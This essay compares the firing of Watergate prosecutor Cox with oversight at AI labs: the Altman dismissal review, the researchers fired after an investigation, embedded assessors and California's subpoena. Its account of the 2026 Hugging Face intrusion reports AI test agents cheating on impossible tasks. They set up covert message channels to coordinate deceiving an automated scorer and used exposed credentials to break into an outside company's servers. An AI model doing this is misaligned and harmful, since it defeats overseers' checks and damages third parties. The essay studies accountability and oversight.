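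The Supreme Court held in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985) that a company's current management controls its attorney-client privilege. Former managers cannot overrule their successors, even about their own conversations with the company's lawyers. This rule helps an investigator until the chief executive wins. When Toner and McCauley left, control of the company's legal advice passed to the new board, so they could not release that advice to defend their decision to fire Altman.

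Privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. Altman's ordinary messages to Murati would not become privileged just because a lawyer later read them, so a court could still order OpenAI to produce them.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed the special committee that oversaw the promised review. They interviewed several law firms and, on December 8, hired WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. OpenAI published the committee's summary of the findings on March 8, 2024:

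- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to his dismissal, and the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons.
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors, customers or business partners.
- The board had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
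- The board had acted within its "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his seat. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for staff.

In some respects the review followed the usual advice for special committees. Its two members, Taylor and Summers, had not been on the board during the events, and D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, was left out. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, though he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

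The timing was a bigger problem, because it left neither board much freedom to follow the evidence. The old board dismissed Altman before making a full inquiry. Taylor and Summers joined the board under the settlement that restored him, so he had been promised his job back before they took over. If they had found that he had deceived the old directors, they would have had to consider dismissing him again, only months after most of the staff had threatened to leave over the first dismissal.

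The published findings confirm that the old directors had lost trust in Altman, but they also leave out the most important finding, whether he had given them good reason to. The finding that his conduct did not "mandate" removal doesn't settle this, because a board may dismiss a chief executive without being forced to. One reader of Mowshowitz's post guessed that lying to the board would mandate removal and thought that, if so, the summary suggests WilmerHale found no evidence that Altman had lied. The inference is reasonable, but the lawyers may have used a different standard, and OpenAI has not published their report.

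The decision to withhold the report was OpenAI's, since Altman had no personal privilege over it. The company had good reason to be cautious, because witnesses may have expected their words to stay private, and publication could have weakened the company's privilege just after Elon Musk, another co-founder, had first sued it. But the board could have published a short account of the main allegations and said which ones the lawyers had confirmed.

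Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they stood by the dismissal. They saw Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs for OpenAI's ability to govern itself, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). Taylor and Summers replied that they did not accept their claims about events at OpenAI. They pointed out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that both women had given ample evidence to the review. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

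They also wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required replacing Altman. The finding they quoted in support is narrower, because it describes the old board's motives. Directors who dismiss a chief executive because they can't believe him may not be acting on a safety concern, but they also can't rely on what he tells them about safety. Mowshowitz thought the new directors' reply contradicted almost nothing Toner had said. Their experience of Altman is also weak evidence about his earlier conduct, because an executive who has just survived a dismissal has a strong reason to be open with a new board.

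### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Much of the evidence described here became public because Musk sued OpenAI. He had left its board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich insiders, and also sued Microsoft. Musk had an obvious commercial interest in damaging OpenAI, but his lawsuit allowed him to seek documents by court order, a power that no safety officer has. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's dismissal, as MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reported.

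Even with a court's help, the evidence came slowly. At Sutskever's deposition, the lawyers argued over whether he should have handed over his memo about Brockman. *OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt Bid, For Now* (Koenig, 2025) reports that later that month a magistrate refused, for the time being, to let Musk begin contempt proceedings against an OpenAI co-founder. The co-founder had limited what he would say in a second deposition and put conditions on a key document.

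At the trial in spring 2026, Murati said in video testimony that her concern had been about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony supports part of Sutskever's memo, but not independently, since she was his main source. It is also hard to reconcile with her efforts to bring Altman back in 2023, unless she thought losing him would do more harm than keeping him.

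Altman said he believed he was trustworthy. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied that there had surely been times in his life when he had not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about nonprofits. He was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. He said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right, because the next model might not be safe. But Schizer was only assuming these facts, and Sutskever's testimony shows that the directors' main document did little to establish them.

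The trial did not establish them either. In May the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Musk vowed to appeal. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that even if he had sued in time, the main issue would have been whether the founders had misused his donations and broken their promises to him. The court could have decided that without ruling on whether Altman had misled his directors.

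### Formal power and the power to leave

Cox worked under the man he was investigating, and he lost his job for refusing to stop seeking the tapes. OpenAI's directors were above Altman and could dismiss him, see the company's records, hire lawyers and decide the scope of an inquiry, and no executive could overrule them. They still could not make his dismissal last, because Altman also had support outside the board. Hundreds of employees were willing to follow him, and Microsoft was willing to employ them all.

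In both cases, pressure from outside the formal chain of command made the people behind a dismissal back down within weeks. In 1973 the public and Congress forced Nixon to restore the prosecutor's office, though not Cox, because they wanted the investigation to continue. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft wanted Altman back, and both had money at stake. Many employees held equity that depended on the company's survival, and Nadella testified that he had wanted to protect Microsoft's investment. Outside pressure can protect an investigator only if the people applying it want to know what the investigation would find.

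Another explanation for the board's defeat is that it had enough power but used it badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher whose views Mowshowitz reports, thought the directors meant well and that their decision was wrong but not unreasonable. He argued that they then owed everyone with a stake in the company a clear and convincing explanation. Mowshowitz is much more critical of Altman but agrees that they owed one. He asks why the directors, who had considered the dismissal for weeks, did not get written statements from the two executives who had brought them evidence.

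This explanation accounts for a good deal. In 1973 anyone could see that Cox had been fired while seeking evidence that a court had ordered Nixon to produce. In 2023 OpenAI's staff heard only that Altman had not been candid, without specifics, and then that there had been no malfeasance. By Monday the board had given employees who were undecided on Friday almost no reason to side with it. The directors had also appointed an interim chief executive who did not support their decision, and they could have found that out beforehand.

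Better preparation might still not have been enough. The board could have put Altman on leave, openly formed a special committee and published its main findings before deciding whether to dismiss him. This would have given the staff a reason to wait and allowed lawyers to question Kwon, Yoon and others. But it would also have given Altman weeks to rally support. If he and Brockman had kept their seats, the four directors would have needed all four of their votes for a majority. Sutskever, one of the four, changed sides within days of the dismissal. If he had done so during an inquiry, the board would have split three to three.

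Microsoft could still have hired OpenAI's staff after a careful report. But if independent lawyers had found Altman dishonest, fewer employees might have wanted to leave, and Microsoft might have been more reluctant to back him. If the lawyers had cleared him, the directors would have avoided dismissing him on evidence they had not checked.

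## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers around October 1, 2026. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had formal power over him, but these researchers had no power over anyone above them. Two had worked on the investigation of OpenAI's most serious known safety failure, and one of those two was the technical contact for the outsiders examining it. No publicly known event at an AI lab more closely resembles the firing of Cox, but the facts are much less clear than in his case.

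### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of AI agents (models that work through a task on their own) exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of these tasks are impossible. Many of the agents assigned an impossible task looked for a way to cheat.

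The most detailed outside account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a store of software packages and worked out how to leave messages for each other in it. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they worked together on ways to deceive it. On July 10 one agent found working credentials for the model-sharing site Hugging Face exposed on the internet. About 700 agents then joined an attack on the site, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

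The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27 about agents using a message board to move around the network, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that in hindsight some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

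An investigator could therefore ask both what the agents did and what OpenAI's managers knew and decided. The second question is more awkward for the company. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress, citing The New York Times, say that months before the attack, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

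### What METR could examine

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible. It brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for what its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls a "third-party assessment of the model behavior". They agreed terms on July 29. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all.

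The three had no direct access to OpenAI's systems but could ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI used a broader search and supplied nearly 1,200. METR estimates that the final set captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the week of the attack. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

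There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the attackers. METR found that they made many mistakes, and it could not rule out that they had lied. (An unreleased research model had powered nearly all the other attackers.)

The tightest limit was on scope. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered:

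- the models involved and the instructions they had received
- the agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration
- any steps the agents took to conceal what they were doing
- whether the benchmark had contributed to their behaviour, a question OpenAI added

All seven were about the agents. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. METR therefore had no mandate to ask why the staff on call had let the test continue or what executives had done about earlier warnings, and even a perfect set of transcripts would have shown very little about management.

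OpenAI also chose the dates under review, June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything METR read came from the last week of that period. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but both were out of scope.

METR could publish the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits it values at about $400,000.

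METR also acknowledged that it needs good relations with AI companies and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Altman could not dismiss METR's staff, but they still had a reason to keep OpenAI's goodwill.

Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut thought these limits were too tight. In a letter to Altman on September 9, Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. By then, other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused any of METR's requests, and when the company's Safety and Security Committee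 had learned of the breaches.

METR's account supports the complaint about scope. The formal period was eighteen days, but in practice METR had data from about one week. METR also calls OpenAI "very forthcoming" and says that the company supplied more data when asked, so its account does not suggest that OpenAI stonewalled the investigators. The two assessments are compatible, because a company can answer freely once it has agreed which questions are excluded.

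### The dismissals

METR and OpenAI both published their reports on August 26. On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The table gives the researchers' own accounts, from X posts quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

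| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during its investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody gave him details or put anything in writing |
| Balesni | Alignment researcher who worked on the Hugging Face investigation | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property, and the reason was a pretext |
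| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked |

Korbak says he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It calls this a breach of trust and says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each of them had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also showed NPR an internal memo from a research leader telling staff that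 OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

OpenAI has not publicly specified what any of the three did. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

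Greenblatt had been one of the three outside investigators, so OpenAI staff might have been helping him understand the data, or they might have been giving him material that the company had decided not to release. The use of disappearing messages does not show which, because many people use that setting for ordinary privacy. It also erases the record that could have settled the question. Sutskever's use of disappearing email in 2023 was easier to understand, because he was writing to directors who were entitled to the information.

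OpenAI may also have been looking for the source of a leak in September. On September 1, The Information published an article about safety concerns over a technique behind GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model. When OpenAI released Astra two days later, it disclosed that the model's reasoning would be harder for people to monitor. Korbak had helped look into why. The researchers deny being the article's source. Korbak had also posted about Astra on X, and Blumenthal cited the post in his letter to Altman. An executive might have resented that, but nobody has produced evidence that it contributed to the dismissal.

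### The letter to the safety committees

On October 8 Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They say that they acted within "the working norms of the time", and argue that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now get someone fired, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. They ask OpenAI to keep working with outside assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to give staff clear procedures.

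OpenAI replied publicly that it agreed with these recommendations. The researchers had feared that it would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR, but in November OpenAI announced that METR would be one of its embedded assessors. They also feared that colleagues would become afraid to speak, which is harder to check. The evidence comes mostly from the three themselves, who have an obvious interest in the matter, but such fear is reasonable to expect. Fear among employees would also limit what any assessor can find out. METR could not search OpenAI's systems, so it relied on employees to explain how they had assembled the data and what might be missing. An employee who has just seen a colleague lose his job over conversations with METR may answer only the exact question asked.

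The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Talking to METR could have been Korbak's job, as he says, and he could still have done it in a way OpenAI's rules forbade. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. This suggests he was careful, but also that he was deciding for himself what counted as sensitive. If OpenAI's policy required someone else's approval, he could have broken it in good faith. Wang's reply explains why she still had access to the inbox, but if she did open it after she stopped needing it, the reply doesn't explain why.

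OpenAI has legitimate reasons to be strict. Its own agents had just stolen hundreds of its secrets, and a description of its infrastructure could help the next attacker. A company also cannot let every employee decide which secrets to share with a friend outside it. But these reasons best justify a rule that staff knew about and that OpenAI enforced evenly. Outsiders have not seen the policies and do not know how others who worked with METR behaved, so they cannot tell whether the rule met those conditions.

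OpenAI has faced a similar accusation before. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* describes how OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, in 2024 for an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had earlier given him an official warning for sharing a memo about weak security with the board, and that interviewers questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty before he was fired. This too is a dismissed employee's account. If it is accurate, the warning is more troubling than anything alleged in 2026, because the board is supposed to hear about security problems.

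### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

Representative Greg Casar of Texas said in early October that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. The three researchers' contacts with outside groups probably did not make them whistleblowers in the legal sense. In a post that Nolan quotes, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the think tank LawAI, explained that California law protects employees who disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or within their own company. It does not protect disclosures to the press or other private parties.

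Two California statutes matter most here. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers employees in general, but they must reasonably believe that the information they disclose reveals a violation of a law or regulation. SB 53 covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are covered if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if they don't suspect that anyone has broken the law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

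Korbak and Balesni were probably the kind of employees SB 53 was meant to protect. The intrusion into Hugging Face seems to have been far from a catastrophe, but a researcher who had read the transcripts might reasonably have worried about the next intrusion. If either man had reported that concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, OpenAI could not lawfully have punished him for it. Both statutes also protect reports to a colleague with the authority to investigate. OpenAI had given METR's investigators some authority of that kind, but they were not OpenAI employees.

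Bullock added that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. He didn't give reasons in that post, but there are some obvious ones. Anyone can call a group a safety organisation, and its staff may have no legal duty to keep what they learn confidential. An employee could give valuable secrets to a sympathetic group and then claim immunity. A regulator, by contrast, has legal duties of confidentiality and can act on what it learns.

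The main counterargument is that regulators may not understand what they hear. Current and former employees of AI companies made a related point in a 2024 open letter, reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. METR would fit that description well.

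A narrower rule could meet most of the objection. The law could protect employees who give information to an evaluator their company has engaged, if the information concerns the subject the evaluator was engaged to examine. The company would already have vetted the evaluator and agreed confidentiality terms. This rule would probably cover Korbak's official dealings with METR. It might not cover private chats with Greenblatt, particularly if they went beyond the seven questions or took place after the investigation ended.

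The three might still have a case under existing law if they raised safety concerns inside OpenAI and can show that this contributed to their dismissal. Under California's general statute, the company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. To do so, it would have to describe the violations it has so far kept vague. But an employee who was only doing an assigned job, as Korbak says he was, may not have made a protected disclosure. A European data protection officer has stronger protection because the law forbids dismissing the officer for doing the job, whether or not the officer has reported wrongdoing.

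### The response in Congress

On October 29, Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The letter contained eleven sets of questions, with a deadline of November 13.

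The twenty Democrats asked the right questions, but their party was in the minority in the House and could not compel an answer. They had to rely mainly on publicity because, unlike the senators considering Richardson's nomination in 1973, they could not withhold a confirmation that the administration needed.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, had introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would give employees a federal claim against retaliation, with reinstatement among the remedies. As introduced, it covers reports to regulators, Congress and superiors inside the company, so it would not protect a disclosure to METR either. In his letter, Blumenthal promoted his own bill, which would require independent audits of AI systems. That bill could help someone in Korbak's position more than a whistleblower law would. If the law required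 the audit, an employee who answered the auditor's questions would be helping the company meet a legal duty, and the company would have less freedom to define the auditor's scope.

### How far the comparison with Cox goes

Cox and the OpenAI researchers lost their jobs after working on inquiries that could embarrass their employers. Both employers controlled most of the evidence and had tried to settle in advance how much of it outsiders would see. But METR accepted limits on its access before it started, while Nixon tried to impose the Stennis proposal on Cox, who already had a court order.

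Cox was running his own investigation, while Korbak was helping other people with theirs. Korbak's position was closer to that of a White House clerk assigned to find tapes for the prosecutor. Such a clerk may be just as important to an inquiry as the prosecutor, but is much easier to replace without anyone noticing.

The two investigations also had different targets. Cox was seeking evidence about the President's own conduct, and the President ordered his dismissal to stop him. METR was studying the behaviour of AI agents. No public evidence shows that Altman ordered the firings or that the three researchers were investigating him. The firings also came too late to obstruct METR's inquiry, because METR had already published its findings. If they harmed oversight, it would be by making the remaining staff more cautious in later inquiries.

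The researchers had no known protection beyond the general law, but even a charter like Cox's would not have settled their case. Judge Gesell could rule without weighing any evidence about Cox's conduct because the government admitted that Cox had committed no extraordinary impropriety. OpenAI says that the researchers repeatedly broke its rules. If that is true, many for-cause clauses would have allowed it to fire them, but someone would first have had to find out whether it was true.

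### Who could have judged the cause

OpenAI investigated the researchers, decided that they were guilty and announced the result. Most companies handle misconduct this way, and it is usually good enough. It is less satisfactory when employees are accused of talking to people who were investigating the company.

METR could say what it received through official channels, but it declined to comment to NPR. It also depends on OpenAI for access, so neither side could treat it as a neutral judge.

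The Safety and Security Committee was better placed because it can demand information from management. It could have read the investigation file, compared the alleged violations with what other staff did during METR's visits, and spoken with the three researchers in private. But its published remit covers safety processes and model releases, and the researchers wrote to it only after losing their jobs. Its role would have been clearer if OpenAI had required the committee's approval before dismissing anyone assigned to help an outside inquiry.

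A court could look at the evidence more independently, but only if the researchers had a legal claim that depended on why they were dismissed, and most at-will employees have no such claim. California's attorney general, who had already subpoenaed OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents, could examine the firings if they seemed relevant to that inquiry, but his job would be to enforce the law, not to review personnel decisions.

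Even without an independent judge, OpenAI could have explained the evidence to the three researchers and given them a chance to respond, as the Supreme Court required for Lisa Cook. Korbak says he never learned which of his communications had caused the problem. OpenAI may have good security reasons for telling the public so little, but they hardly apply to Korbak, who already knows any sensitive information he may have shared with METR.

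## Investigators from outside: embedded assessors and government subpoenas

OpenAI could dismiss Korbak but not the METR investigators he was helping, though it could decide whether to let them in and what to show them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside assessors by agreement. At the same time, California and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were using legal powers to demand evidence from labs, partly about the same incidents.

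### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on every leading lab to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether a lab was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during training. He mentioned the supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff as a precedent.

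A METR team had started work by October 15, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

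Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can read this material and give the public their conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR doesn't seem to need a lab's money, since it said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

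However, METR still needs to be let in. This is the main objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

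Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the promise not to veto reports addresses part of the criticism, because it protects what METR writes once it has the evidence. But no law requires Anthropic to keep hosting METR, so the company could publish a report it disliked and then decline to host the next assessment. Most of METR's protection comes from the bad publicity that would follow, much as it did when Nixon fired Cox.

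### What Anthropic redacted

METR published two reports about Anthropic on November 5. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

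METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that METR can disagree with its host in public. After reading a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had an effective veto, it would probably have tried to block the statement about the threshold.

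The redactions matter more when the evidence is ambiguous. According to METR, much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure about it. Readers must therefore rely on METR's judgment where a second opinion would be most useful. Anthropic, the company under examination, decides what to redact, whereas in 1974 a judge decided which parts of Nixon's tapes would stay under seal.

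METR also describes the company's right broadly, as covering "any non-public information" in the two reports. Anthropic seems to have used it mainly to protect technical secrets. But a private message in which a chief executive overruled a test would also be non-public, so an investigator of executives would want a narrower clause that didn't cover evidence of misconduct.

### OpenAI's pilots

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, were more modest. They are with METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each has an agreed scope.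 The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in detail. The table groups them by the ways a superior can normally control an investigator, and also covers publication and disputes.

| Lever | Terms of the Transluce pilot |
|---|---|
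| Appointment | OpenAI reviews and approves each member of the team, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Pay and budget | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace |
| Scope | The tests OpenAI uses after a model's main training to look for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Access to records | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on any further request |
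| Publication | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may publish no results about internal-only models |
| Disputes | First to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly |
| Existence | Six weeks from early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. It doesn't mention in its announcement whether either side can end the pilot early, but because the pilot has only six weeks to run, OpenAI could get much the same effect by answering requests slowly.

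Two of the terms are better than they look. Transluce will report publicly what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal would do some harm to OpenAI's reputation. Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. Altman no longer sits on that committee, so at least some directors would see an awkward result even if he tried to withhold it.

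Apollo's pilot is longer, with six of its staff due to spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work in public, and soon used it. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

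Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees but also welcomes the programme, because the partners are credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but suspects that OpenAI cited the accord because it was retreating from Altman's stronger pledge.

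OpenAI's protocols for the pilots also cover assessors' discussions with employees. That could help someone in Korbak's position, because a clear written rule would protect employees who followed it and make it easier to see whether the company had followed it too.

### The chief executive's own messages

None of these assessors has a published right to read executives' messages. Transluce's list of materials consists of models, tests, transcripts and safety documents. Apollo's four questions are all about how models behave. Either team might find a document showing that a manager ignored a bad result, but it would have no mandate to find out why.

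METR's role at Anthropic is broader. If its job includes verifying that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, as Amodei proposed, it could reasonably ask who approved an exception and what the directors knew about it. But employee-like access would not normally include the chief executive's email, because ordinary employees cannot read it. METR would probably have to ask Amodei for his messages, and he could refuse.

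### California's subpoena

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand such messages without an invitation. His office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta wanted more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

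Investigative subpoenas of this kind normally rest on California's Government Code, which lets heads of state departments investigate suspected violations of law, inspect records and question witnesses under oath. Other states have similar powers. In August, for example, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear with listed documents under the state's deceptive trade practices law.

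If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena in California, the attorney general has to ask a court to order it to. A judge can punish disobedience of that order as contempt. Enforcing the subpoena therefore depends on a judge, as it did for Jaworski. But Bonta doesn't need OpenAI to grant him the right to go to court, and OpenAI cannot revoke his authority while the judge is considering the matter.

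On November 16 California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its business. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and endangering people by testing dangerous models without proper monitoring. It also accuses the company of having "thwarted" the investigation. By Bonta's account, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Nixon similarly responded to a subpoena for tapes in April 1974 by publishing edited transcripts.

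OpenAI disputes this account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major lab has found. Less than seven weeks had passed since the September subpoena, and large companies often negotiate for longer than that over what they must produce.

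Still, the investigation got OpenAI to tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An assessor studying one incident would have had no reason to count the others.

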